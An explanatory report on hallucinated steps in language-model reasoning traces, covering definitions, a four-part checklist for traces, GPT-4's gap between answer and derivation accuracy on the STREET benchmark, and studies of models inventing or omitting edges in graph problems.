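# Hallucination in the Reasoning Steps of Language Models, and Why It Costs More in Structured Tasks than in Question Answering

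## Reasoning steps, unsupported claims and structured tasks

A large language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage x₁, …, xₙ is therefore a product:

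P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Each factor depends on all the text before it, and that includes text the model generated a moment earlier.

This matters when a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The intermediate text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and each step in it states a premise or draws a conclusion from earlier steps. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on annotated traces, formalizes this as a model taking a question q and a prompt p and producing steps c₁, c₂, …, c_T and then an answer a. When the model generates c₅, its input includes the four earlier steps as well as the question. If c₂ contains a wrong number, nothing in the generation procedure marks that number as less reliable than the numbers the user supplied. The model can still correct it, but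 only by generating the correction in a later step.

The simplest way to get a trace is to ask for one. Adding "let's think step by step" to a question can be enough to make an ordinary model write out its working, without changing its parameters. Developers of reasoning models do change the parameters, by training the model, mostly with reinforcement learning, to write long traces before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule rewards some of the attempts, and training makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. The score is often an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Reasoning models can revise earlier steps, and they tend to do better than ordinary models on mathematics, logic and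 programming. Some providers show users the full trace, while others show only a summary or nothing.

### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" has changed meaning several times. In machine translation research, it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the original document does not support, even if it is true. When chatbots arrived, it came to cover fluent falsehoods in general.

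*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which these usages conflict. A passage in the prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London, and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might accept it because it is true.

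The two researchers disagree about whether to check factuality, meaning whether a claim is true, or faithfulness to a source, meaning whether the supplied evidence supports the claim. The answer about Holmes is factual but unfaithful. A claim can also be faithful but false, as when a summary accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake.

Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluator state three things in advance: a reference world W, which fixes what is true for the task; a view, the part of W that the model can see; and a conflict policy P, which determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The answer about Holmes is a hallucination if W is the passage and the policy ranks the passage above outside knowledge, but not if W is the real world.

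Their companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), applies the definition to artificial settings such as grid worlds and chess, where a program can store every fact about W. It tests a dozen frontier and open models. The frontier models were close to perfect on information they had directly observed, but they still made errors about things they had to remember and about what would follow from a given situation. Both weaknesses matter in a long trace, which consists largely of carrying results forward and working out what follows from them.

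A somewhat wider definition suits reasoning better. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and first-party reports, define hallucination as generated content that lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference. The difference matters for claims that nobody can show to be true or false. If a task requires every statement to come from a supplied document, an unsupported statement is already a failure. If the task is an open search for facts about the world, failing to find a source leaves the claim unknown, which Yu and colleagues count as neither a pass nor a fail.

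A reasoning step can also reach a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises. A definition of hallucination that covers only false claims about the world would exclude such a step, unless the evaluator also counts the inference itself as a claim to be judged. That would be a serious omission in a proof. In reasoning, a hallucinated step is therefore one that its stated frame of reference does not support, which may be the prompt, a source, known facts or the rules of inference.

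This broad definition puts a slip in arithmetic under the same heading as an invented court case, though many people would call the slip an ordinary mistake. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world, which would exclude, for instance, a poor plan based on a correct picture. Figures for hallucination under the two definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

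Reading a trace for unsupported steps cannot show whether it reports the computation that produced the answer. Establishing deception also requires evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation, and a false statement alone does not provide that evidence.

### Four checks on a trace

Yu and colleagues break the diagnosis of a suspect trace into several checks, four of which concern the reasoning itself. (A fifth asks whether releasing the answer broke a policy fixed in advance, which is a matter of deployment.)

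The evaluator checks a reasoning trace for four failures. An unsupported premise is a hallucinated step that introduces a claim that is false or not given. An invalid inference is a hallucinated step whose conclusion does not follow from its premises. Error reuse occurs when a later step depends on an earlier hallucinated one; merely repeating the error, or mentioning it and then discarding it, does not count. The fourth failure is a contradiction between the trace and the final answer. For each failure, the evaluator records whether it is confirmed, it is ruled out, or the evidence is insufficient.

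The division between premises and inferences has some independent support. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people annotate individual steps in traces from ten models, all on tasks that require reasoning over a given text. They derived their categories by clustering the errors, which fell into two families: failures of grounding in the text and failures of deduction.

Finding the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33 illustrates the checks. The usual shortcut is to replace each factor with its remainder before multiplying, which leaves the final remainder unchanged. Since 33 × 31 = 1023, 1024 leaves a remainder of 1 (1024 mod 33 = 1). The other factors leave 24, 27 and 30. Then 24 × 27 = 648, which leaves 21, and 21 × 30 = 630, which leaves the answer, 3.

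The trace that Yu and colleagues examine comes from Shen and colleagues' collection, which covers four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are small or older by the standards of late 2026, so the example illustrates a kind of failure but not how often current models make it. Step 3 of the trace wrongly gives 1024 mod 33 as 29. The trace then gives three more wrong remainders, uses them in later products, and reaches a final answer of 27.

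The check for unsupported premises finds no error, because the numbers used come from the question. The check on inferences catches step 3, because redoing the division gives 1. The check for reuse catches the products that depend on the wrong remainders. Comparing the trace with the answer finds no error, because the wrong answer, 27, follows from the faulty working.

Finding the first error is also only part of the repair. If the remainder 29 had been the only mistake, the result would have been 29 × 3 = 87, which leaves 21. The trace's answer of 27 reflects other mistakes too, so anyone fixing it has to recalculate every remainder and then every product that uses them.

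The model fails differently in a second case from the survey, where it has to work out which of three statements are enough to determine a two-digit number. In steps 2 to 7, it correctly finds that statement I combined with either II or III gives 43. In step 8, it treats II and III as sufficient, although both give only the difference between the two digits. No later step relies on this error, but the model still chooses an answer option that contradicts its correct earlier results.

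| Check | Remainder problem | Digit puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported premise | No failure | No failure |
| Invalid inference | Step 3: 29 instead of 1 | Step 8: II and III treated as sufficient |
| Error reuse | Later products use the wrong remainders | No failure |
| Mismatch between trace and answer | No failure: the working leads to 27 | The chosen option contradicts steps 2 to 7 |

A grader who looks only at answers would mark both cases wrong and learn nothing about how to fix them. The error in the remainder problem has to be corrected before it spreads, while the puzzle requires checking the chosen option against the results already written down.

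All of these checks depend on seeing the steps. If the provider shows only a summary that mentions modular arithmetic and the result 27, readers can't see the bad division at step 3, so they can't check inference or reuse. If the provider shows only the answer, they can't compare it with the trace either. They can still check the answer itself, because recalculating from the question gives 3 whatever the provider discloses. A calculator used this way is an external checker, meaning something other than the model's own judgement that tests a step or a result. It can stop the wrong number from going out, but it can't show where the reasoning went wrong.

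People applying the checks agree fairly well, though agreement varies by check. Two members of the survey's laboratory independently labelled 48 full traces containing 334 steps. Yu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for error reuse. The two agreed completely on mismatches between trace and answer, but only four traces contained one. Agreement was lowest on premises, plausibly because it is often debatable whether a problem has given a fact or merely suggested it. The annotators also received traces already divided into steps, and the choice of divisions affects the result, because a step that contains both a correct operation and a faulty one looks faulty as a whole.

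### Answers and derivations

How much harm a hallucinated step does depends on what the user wanted. In open-ended answering, where a model answers a question in free text, the reader usually judges only the answer or its separate claims. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and replies that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation and surrealism. The winner was Jon Fosse. A grader can split the reply into a false claim (Murakami won) and a true one (he writes novels on those themes) and look up each separately, without considering how the model came to think of Murakami.

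In a structured task, the derivation, plan or proof is the product, so every step matters. *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of multi-step problems, includes one that asks how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A correct derivation uses "48" and "half as many" to conclude that she sold 24 in May, then uses 48 and 24 to conclude that she sold 72 altogether. The model has to record which premises each conclusion uses. The result is a reasoning graph, a network whose links run one way, from premises to conclusions, and never form a loop.

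A trace could instead get the 24 from the number of hours in a day. The total would still be 72, but the derivation would be invalid. Answer accuracy is the share of problems whose final answer is right, whatever the steps. Derivation accuracy is the share for which the answer and every step are judged correct, so it can never be higher than answer accuracy. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) helped prompt interest in the gap between the two scores. They reported in *SEER* that GPT-4 excelled at answering such questions but did poorly on the reasoning graphs, and attributed this to hallucination.

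Many tasks fall somewhere between a trivia question and a proof. A multi-hop question, such as one asking where the director of a certain film was born, requires a small derivation because the model must find one fact to look up another, but graders often check only the final answer. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, most such questions involve at most two steps, while the questions in their benchmark average 7.8 steps and about a quarter need more than ten. The benchmark also differs in what can be graded, because Ribeiro and colleagues added reasoning graphs to existing question-answering datasets. The problem about Natalia's clips is therefore ordinary question answering if the grader checks only the answer, 72, but a structured task if the grader also reads the graph.

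## GPT-4 on the STREET benchmark: right answers, wrong derivations

Chen and colleagues reported a gap between the accuracy of GPT-4's answers and that of its reasoning graphs on STREET, the benchmark that contains the question about Natalia's clips. The evidence that hallucination does more harm in structured tasks starts with this gap. Whether hallucination explains it depends on where the benchmark's graphs came from and what counts as matching them.

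### How STREET turns questions into graphs

Ribeiro and colleagues built STREET from five existing question sets. ARC contains grade-school science questions. GSM8K and AQUA-RAT contain mathematical word problems, and those in AQUA-RAT have five answer options. AR-LSAT contains logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Each SCONE problem consists of a description of a toy world, such as a row of beakers holding coloured chemicals, and a list of actions. The task is to work out the final state.

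A script first cuts each question into short numbered pieces, mostly at punctuation marks. These pieces are the premises available to the solver. Every reasoning step then gets a number and a list of the premises and earlier steps it uses.

Ribeiro and colleagues generated the SCONE graphs with a program, because SCONE already records the state of its toy world after each action. These graphs contain 130,482 of the benchmark's 151,093 steps. The science graphs came from EntailmentBank, an older dataset that Chen and colleagues also used to test GPT-4. GSM8K and AQUA-RAT came with worked solutions in prose, and annotators marked which premises each line used. AR-LSAT had no worked solutions, so annotators received the answers and wrote the steps themselves.

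The annotators were mostly experts with a university education, and they had no time limit. Each step went through two passes, with a third to settle disagreements. Agreement on whether a given link belongs in a graph was good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79. For the mathematical sets, however, this figure measures agreement on how to link steps that someone had already written. Two people solving the same problem from scratch might still write different steps.

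The finished graph for Natalia's clips has six nodes:

| Node | Content | Premises it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April | Given |
| 2 | She sold half as many in May | Given |
| 3 | How many did she sell altogether? | Given |
| 4 | 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May | 1, 2 |
| 5 | 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether | 1, 3, 4 |
| 6 | The answer is 72 | 3, 5 |

Node 3 is the question, which would not ordinarily be a premise. It appears because the annotation guidelines ask for every graph to include the question and the answer. A solver who derived 72 from nodes 1 and 4 alone would have reasoned correctly but drawn a different graph.

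### What counts as a match

Graph accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's answer is right and its graph matches the reference graph. To test for a match, a program pairs the steps in the two graphs according to the premises they descend from, then compares the text of each pair. For SCONE, the texts must be identical, which is reasonable because its sentences follow a fixed pattern ("position 5 has no person"). For ARC and AR-LSAT, each pair must score above 0.25 on BLEURT, a trained similarity model. For the two mathematical sets, the program checks that both steps contain the same numbers.

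The number test can reject correct steps and accept wrong ones. From "48 / 2 = 24" the program extracts 48, 2 and 24. If a model wrote "half of 48 is 24", the program would find only 48 and 24, and the step would fail. A derivation that went straight to 48 + 48/2 = 72 in one line would fail too. One failed step is enough to fail the whole graph. But "48 / 24 = 2" would pass because it contains the right three numbers.

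Graph accuracy is therefore only a proxy for derivation accuracy. It measures how often a model reproduces one particular derivation, but a problem may have several valid ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues also define a softer score, graph similarity. It starts from the number of edits δ (adding, deleting or replacing a node or a link) needed to turn the model's graph Gp into the reference graph Gg, and scales that number by the size of the larger graph:

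similarity = 1 − δ(Gp, Gg) / max(|Np| + |Ep|, |Ng| + |Eg|)

Here |N| is the number of nodes in a graph and |E| the number of links. The graph for Natalia's clips has six nodes and seven links. If a model left out only the link from the question to node 5, one edit would repair the graph, so its similarity would be 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92, but its graph accuracy would be 0. Chen and colleagues report only graph accuracy for STREET, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether the incorrect graphs were nearly correct or made no sense.

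### The scores

Chen and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to test SEER, a system that builds a graph one step at a time. SEER runs on T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters. They trained it on reference graphs and then improved it with reinforcement learning that rewards individual steps. They used GPT-4 as a comparison.

The evaluation used gpt-4-1106-preview with three worked examples in the prompt. Because GPT-4 was expensive to run, the test set was 50 random problems from each of four STREET datasets, leaving out ARC. The evaluation tested three prompting methods: ordinary chain-of-thought; ReAct, which alternates between a written thought and a proposed step; and Tree of Thoughts, in which the model generates five candidate next steps and then votes for the most promising. The published STREET scores are the best of the three.

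| Dataset | GPT-4 answer accuracy | GPT-4 graph accuracy | GPT-4 right answers with a matching graph | SEER answer accuracy | SEER graph accuracy | SEER right answers with a matching graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE | 66% | 32% | 48% | 72.4% | 64.8% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 94% | 10% | 11% | 21.4% | 13.4% | 63% |
| AQUA-RAT | 78% | 4% | 5% | 37.6% | 8.1% | 22% |
| AR-LSAT | 32% | 2% | 6% | 33.5% | 7.2% | 21% |

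The columns for right answers with a matching graph show graph accuracy divided by answer accuracy. This division gives the correct share because a graph with a wrong answer never counts as a match. GPT-4's shares are approximate if its best answer score and best graph score came from different prompting methods.

GPT-4 solved 47 of the 50 GSM8K problems but matched only 5 graphs. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 84% to 98% for answers and 4% to 21% for graphs, so the gap is too wide to be sampling error.

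The comparison with SEER is much less certain. SEER's scores on GSM8K (13.4%), AQUA-RAT and AR-LSAT all fall within GPT-4's intervals for those datasets. SEER's graph score is clearly higher only on SCONE, where GPT-4's interval runs from about 21% to 46%.

AR-LSAT is also weak evidence about derivations. A model guessing among five options would get about 10 of 50 puzzles right, and GPT-4 got 16. Some of those 16 correct answers were probably lucky guesses with no good derivation behind them.

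Ribeiro and colleagues had already found this gap in GPT-3, which answered 34.8% of GSM8K problems correctly but matched 0.7% of the graphs. On AQUA-RAT, it answered 40.2% correctly and matched none.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on EntailmentBank, which Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. The dataset contains 1,840 science questions, each with a tree showing how the answer follows from simpler facts. The model has to derive a statement that combines the question and its answer. In Task 1 it gets exactly the facts it needs. In Task 2 those facts are mixed with irrelevant ones. In Task 3 it gets the 25 facts that a search program ranks as most relevant from a large collection.

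On Task 3, GPT-4's trees matched the reference 10.5% to 11.0% of the time, depending on the prompting method, compared with 12.9% for SEER. The test set has 340 questions, so the difference is about six or seven trees. It is also weak evidence about whether correct answers come with correct derivations, because the model has the answer from the start.

Many of the Task 3 failures also began before any reasoning, when the search missed a fact that the reference tree uses. This happened in 58% of the SEER errors that Chen and colleagues examined. SEER failed on 87.1% of the questions, so on roughly half of all questions, no model could have matched the reference tree using only the 25 sentences the search retrieved. GPT-4's prompts also list 25 sentences, so it presumably faced the same limit.

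### Hallucination or mismatch?

Chen and colleagues propose hallucination as the explanation in a single sentence, citing a general survey of the subject. They did not count hallucinated steps in GPT-4's output. A graph can score 0 either because one of its steps has no support or because it differs harmlessly from the reference.

In the SEER paper's error analysis, 10% of a sample of 50 failed trees on Task 2 were in fact valid despite differing from the reference, usually because a tree can have more than one valid structure. For instance, the reference might combine three facts in one step, while SEER combined two first and then added the third.

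Dalvi and colleagues had found more of this in their own earlier system, where about a quarter of 50 failed trees were valid. They also had people judge 50 trees from Task 1. The judges passed 58%, whereas automatic comparison with the reference gave 35.6%.

Both of those systems had trained on reference trees, so they could learn the annotators' habits, such as how much to put into one step. GPT-4 had seen only three examples, so it probably produced more harmless mismatches than they did. The instructions may have added to the problem. The prompts that Chen and colleagues print are for EntailmentBank. They describe a step as using two premises and ask for reasoning that is as concise as possible. If the STREET prompts did the same, they steered GPT-4 away from graphs like the one for Natalia's clips, in which node 5 has three premises.

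Human experts also have trouble matching the reference graphs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave annotators 100 test questions with their answers and asked them to write the graphs from scratch. Their graphs matched the references less closely on AQUA-RAT and AR-LSAT than on the other sets, mainly because those answers can be explained in many valid ways. GPT-4 had its lowest graph scores on the same two sets.

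Some of the reference solutions are wrong. One AQUA-RAT problem has three birds flying at 900 kilometres per hour and asks for their speed in miles per minute, taking a kilometre as 0.6 miles. The reference graph correctly converts the speed to 540 miles per hour, but then multiplies by 60 instead of dividing, which gives 32,400 miles per minute. The correct answer, 9, is not among the options. A model that reasoned correctly would lose credit for both the answer and the graph.

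An AR-LSAT example has a subtler fault. Seven children have to use five lockers, any shared locker must go to one boy and one girl, and a girl called Rachel cannot share. The question is who must share. Two lockers have to be shared and each needs a girl, so the other two girls, Nita and Trisha, must both share. This argument is missing from the reference graph. The graph lists Juan, Nita and Trisha as children who can share, citing two premises that do not establish it, and the step that picks the answer has no premises. By the definition used here, the reference contains hallucinated steps. Two examples cannot show how common such faults are, but a model that wrote out the proper argument would have had little chance of matching this graph.

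SEER's results also suggest that graph accuracy measures something other than sound reasoning. SEER solves only about a fifth of the GSM8K problems, yet 63% of its right answers come with a matching graph, against 11% for GPT-4. If a match meant sound reasoning, SEER would reason far more soundly than GPT-4 on the problems it solves, which seems unlikely for a model that fails four in five. Part of the gap could be selection, since the problems SEER solves are probably short and leave fewer places for two graphs to differ. Its training on the annotation style probably accounts for much of the rest.

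GPT-4's better result on SCONE fits the same reading. SCONE graphs average about nine steps, twice as many as GSM8K graphs, so they offer more opportunities for error. Yet 48% of GPT-4's right answers on SCONE came with a matching graph. In one SCONE problem, five positions hold the figures A, D, E, C and B, and the first action swaps the first and fifth. The next state has to be B, D, E, C, A, and there is a standard sentence for each change, which leaves little room for a different valid derivation. The grading method may also contribute, because the grader takes SCONE's final state from the steps of the graph, which ties the answer score to the graph score.

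Style cannot fully explain the mismatch, though. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a T5 model on the ARC graphs, so it had learned the annotation style, yet it matched only 17.1% of the graphs while answering 93.5% of the questions correctly. Choosing among four options is also easier than writing out a derivation.

Dalvi and colleagues read 100 steps from failed trees and judged 30 correct and 13 nearly correct. The two main faults were conclusions that did not follow from their premises and conclusions that repeated an input sentence.

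On GSM8K, GPT-4 gave 42 right answers whose graphs did not match. All 42 graphs would have to be valid for its derivation accuracy to equal its answer accuracy of 94%. If a quarter of them were valid, the share that Dalvi and colleagues found in their sample, its derivation accuracy would be roughly 31%, which is three times its graph accuracy but still far below 94%.

The STREET figures show that GPT-4 seldom reproduced the reference derivation, even for problems it had solved. They do not show how often its own derivation was unsound. Someone would have to read the 42 graphs to determine that, and to check whether the faulty ones contained unsupported premises, invalid inferences or only missing links. Later studies, such as *ARBOR* (2026), which labels unsupported deductions inside long traces, assess whether the steps themselves are sound.

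### Reading the mistakes directly

The closest thing to a count of hallucinated steps on STREET covers older models. Ribeiro and colleagues read a sample of GPT-3 and T5 outputs with wrong answers. In about 28% of the sampled AQUA-RAT outputs, the last step gave an answer that did not follow from the equation in that step. They call this hallucination, which is an invalid inference in this report's terms. Ordinary calculation errors made up about 12% of the incorrect steps.

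The best direct evidence for GPT-4 comes from *DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a method that generates new reasoning problems from random graphs, so a model is very unlikely to have met them in training. Zhu and colleagues tested a slightly earlier version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0613, and read 20 of its failures on the hardest problems in each of four tasks: arithmetic, deductive logic, abductive logic (working back from a known conclusion to a premise) and reachability (deciding whether a route connects two points in a network). They sorted the failures into five kinds, and the mix varied by task.

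The first kind is a partial calculation error, in which an intermediate result is wrong but the rest of the working is right. In the paper's example, GPT-4 multiplies 0.3333 by 49 and gets 16.3167 instead of 16.3317. It then adds 4.5 and answers 20.8167. The exact value is 20.8333, and the grader allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so the answer failed but would have passed with the correct product. The wrong product is an invalid inference, and adding 4.5 to it is error reuse.

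In the second kind, incorrect reasoning, GPT-4 usually misread a rule. For example, if C is true whenever A or B is true, and C is false, then A and B must both be false. GPT-4 concluded only that one or the other might be. In self-contradictions, it made conflicting assumptions while drawing the same kind of inference. In unsubstantiated responses, mostly in the network tasks, it gave an answer with no working.

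The fifth kind, which Zhu and colleagues call instructional oversight, reverses the STREET pattern of right answers with wrong derivations. In their example, GPT-4 derives a correct formula for a number of about 11.8 billion but does not calculate it, answering only that the result is very large.

None of the five categories covers invented facts. Calculation errors and misread rules count as hallucinated steps only under the broad definition, and a bare answer has no steps to judge. If GPT-4 failed on STREET in the same ways, "hallucination" describes its failures only loosely.

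In the printed examples of incorrect reasoning and self-contradiction, GPT-4 answers that the value cannot be determined, which the paper also lists as the correct answer. In both cases, GPT-4 reaches the right answer through a bad step, and readers can see that step instead of inferring it from a failed match. The examples confirm that the problem is real but do not show how common it is, because Zhu and colleagues set out to sample failures and did not read a sample of successes.

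Around the same time, Arkoudas (2023) argued in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* that answer scores are the wrong way to assess reasoning, because a model can pick the right option by exploiting statistical quirks in a dataset. Someone therefore has to read its explanations by hand. Arkoudas did this for 21 problems, most of them newly written and the rest altered to make them harder to recognise. GPT-4 solved none of them, and its explanations contained basic logical errors. This supports reading derivations, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is worse at derivations than at answers, since it got the answers wrong too. The set was also small and hand-picked, and the title's claim applied to GPT-4 as it was in August 2023.

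Much stronger models still make related mistakes in professional work. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) examines failures on accounting tasks by its three best-performing models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1. Reasoning failures were the most common type. In 7 of the 74 annotated failures, the model derived a correct intermediate result and then dropped or contradicted it.

Models also still invent figures. One task in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) asked for a company valuation based on its annual report. A model gave the year's revenue as $2,949 million, but the report lists $2,977 million, and the model's figure appears nowhere in the relevant passages. Later figures in the task build on earlier ones, and a ratio with a wrong denominator is also wrong, so one unsupported premise like this can make a response fail several checks.

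## How unsupported claims enter a chain of reasoning

A model that gives the wrong revenue for a company may have misread the annual report, recalled a figure from another year or made the number up. The finished answer rarely shows which. Artificial problems make these errors easier to trace because the researcher writes every relevant fact into the prompt and can change one thing at a time.

### Invented facts about the problem

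Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, used graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges that connect some pairs. The solver must give each vertex one of a few colours so that no edge connects two vertices of the same colour, or report that this is impossible.

They tested six reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta and DeepSeek-R1. The main test set had 500 random graphs with eight vertices and four available colours, and 306 of them had a valid colouring. Every prompt listed every edge. Each prompt had two versions, one a mathematical problem about numbered vertices and the other a story about eight people going to a party, none of whom wanted to wear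 the same colour of shirt as a friend. Each model attempted each version five times.

In most errors, the model answered "impossible" for a graph that had a valid colouring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of the colourable graphs in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the party version. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in the mathematical version, and made two and five errors respectively in the party version, out of 2,500 attempts each.

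When Heyman and Zylberberg read DeepSeek-R1's traces, they found that the model sometimes claimed an edge that was not in the prompt. One of their sample problems can show how much damage this does. Its graph has 21 edges, which connect every pair of the vertices 0 to 7 except 0–1, 0–2, 0–4, 1–6, 2–4, 3–6 and 5–7. Four colours are enough:

| Vertex | Colour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 7 | Red, green, blue, yellow | Edges connect all four to one another |
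| 5 | Yellow | It has edges to 1, 2 and 3, but not to 7 |
| 4 | Green | It has edges to 1, 3 and 7, but not to 2 |
| 0 | Green | It has no edge to 2 or 4 |
| 6 | Blue | It has no edge to 3 |

Suppose a model writes that there is an edge between vertices 5 and 7 when the input lists no such edge. Vertex 5 then has neighbours in all four colours, so no colour is left for it, and the model correctly concludes that the graph with this edge is impossible to colour. The trace reuses an unsupported premise, but every inference is valid. Yu and colleagues point out that fixing this kind of error requires going back to the input, because rechecking the logic would find nothing wrong.

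Heyman and Zylberberg used a program to search the responses for invented edges and reviewed the results by hand, so their counts are roughly lower bounds. For each wrong answer of "impossible", they checked whether it would have been right if the invented edges had existed. In the mathematical version, it would have been right in 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 cases but only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at low effort. In the party version, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview was 15 of 16. Invented edges could therefore account for nearly all of these errors in some models but only a small share in others. The Gemini figure is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's because Gemini's trace was hidden, so the count relies on the explanation given with its answer.

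A trace may also omit what produced the answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg designed a test that uses only final answers. The test relies on a bias in which edges the models invent. Although the random graphs had no built-in difference between vertices, the models most often invented the edge between the two highest-numbered ones, 6 and 7. The edge 5–6 was also common, and 5–7 somewhat less so. In the party version, the models most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two names on the list.

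One experiment used 400 colourable graphs with 20 to 23 edges each, and 400 more that also lacked the edge 6–7 and would become impossible to colour if it were added. If invented edges cause wrong answers, the second set should produce more wrong answers, and it did for almost every model and version. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini at low effort, the share of wrong answers that the invented edges would have justified also rose greatly.

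The test doesn't fully separate the effect of invented edges from the difficulty of the graphs. A graph that one extra edge would make impossible to colour tends to have few valid colourings, so it may be harder for other reasons. Heyman and Zylberberg don't report a set built in the same way around the edge 0–1, which would have been equally hard but would have avoided the mistake the models make most often. The invented edges in the traces make it unlikely that difficulty explains the whole rise, but they don't show how much it explains.

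Heyman and Zylberberg checked a rival explanation from their own earlier paper, that reasoning models are bad at searching through possible colourings. Among graphs with the same number of edges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on the ones that are harder to colour without backtracking, whereas poor search should have led to more errors on those graphs.

The models also invented edges in larger problems. On graphs with 12 vertices and six colours, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at high effort failed at most a few per cent of the time, again mostly by answering "impossible". The edge they invented most often was now 10–11. GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, also invented edges when it acted as a critic of proposed colourings.

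Models can lose facts as well as invent them. Heyman and Zylberberg did not look for forgotten edges, which are harder to detect in a trace. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, found many of them in a different task. The model had to find a path between two vertices in a graph with one-way edges, and a path always existed. On some of the largest graphs, they read 40 failed traces from DeepSeek-R1:

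| Error in the trace | Model reported no path (20 traces) | Model gave a wrong path (20 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted an edge partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Missed a branch at the start | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

Some traces contained more than one error. In the printed examples, the omissions are false statements about the prompt, such as a claim that the list has only one edge from a certain vertex, so they also count as unsupported premises.

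The two studies are consistent, because an extra edge can make a colouring impossible while a missing edge can make a path impossible. A model that wrongly answers "impossible" has probably added an edge in the colouring task but left one out in the path task. Checking only for invented edges would therefore miss most of the false reports that no path exists.

These models are old by late 2026, so their error rates may not hold for current models. Newer models probably invent fewer edges, judging by the frontier models' results in *HalluWorld*. But *HalluWorld* uses grid worlds and chess positions rather than lists of edges, and the invented revenue figure shows that the mistake has not disappeared.

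### Facts the model knows but gets wrong

Some premises are not in the prompt, so the model has to supply them from what it learned in training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tried to measure how often a model misstates something it knows. They gave 2,500 mathematics problems to each of two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and analysed the results in four steps:

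1. The small model writes a trace and an answer.
2. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the answer.
3. If the answer is wrong, the larger model finds the first step that sends the reasoning off course. It labels the step a context conflict if it contradicts the problem or an earlier step, and a factual error if it is wrong in itself.
4. The larger model rewrites each factual error as a separate question, and the small model answers it without the rest of the trace. A second failure counts as a knowledge gap. A success counts as a "context-sensitive" error, meaning that the model knew the fact but the surrounding text led it astray.

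Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis of the Instruct model's traces with a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B:

| Result for Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Context-sensitive error | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Context conflict | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| Knowledge gap | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Context-sensitive errors therefore made up 68% of the wrong answers according to the first judge and 59% according to the second. Real gaps in knowledge were rare according to both.

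"Fact" has a wide meaning here that includes arithmetic, algebra and the use of theorems. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to add up the divisors of 220 other than 220 itself. It lists all eleven correctly but gives their sum as 304 instead of 284. In the terms used here, this step is an invalid inference from correct premises, not a forgotten fact about the world.

The bigger problem is that a correct answer on the second try does not show that context caused the first error. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of sum wrong one time in twenty, whatever text surrounds it. Given the same sum again on its own, it will succeed 95% of the time, so the procedure will attribute about 95% of the errors to context, although context caused none of them. A fair test would also restart the model several times from just before the error and compare its failure rate there with its failure rate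 on the sum alone. Hu and colleagues describe no such control, so their 68% is better read as the share of wrong answers that began with a slip the model could avoid on another attempt.

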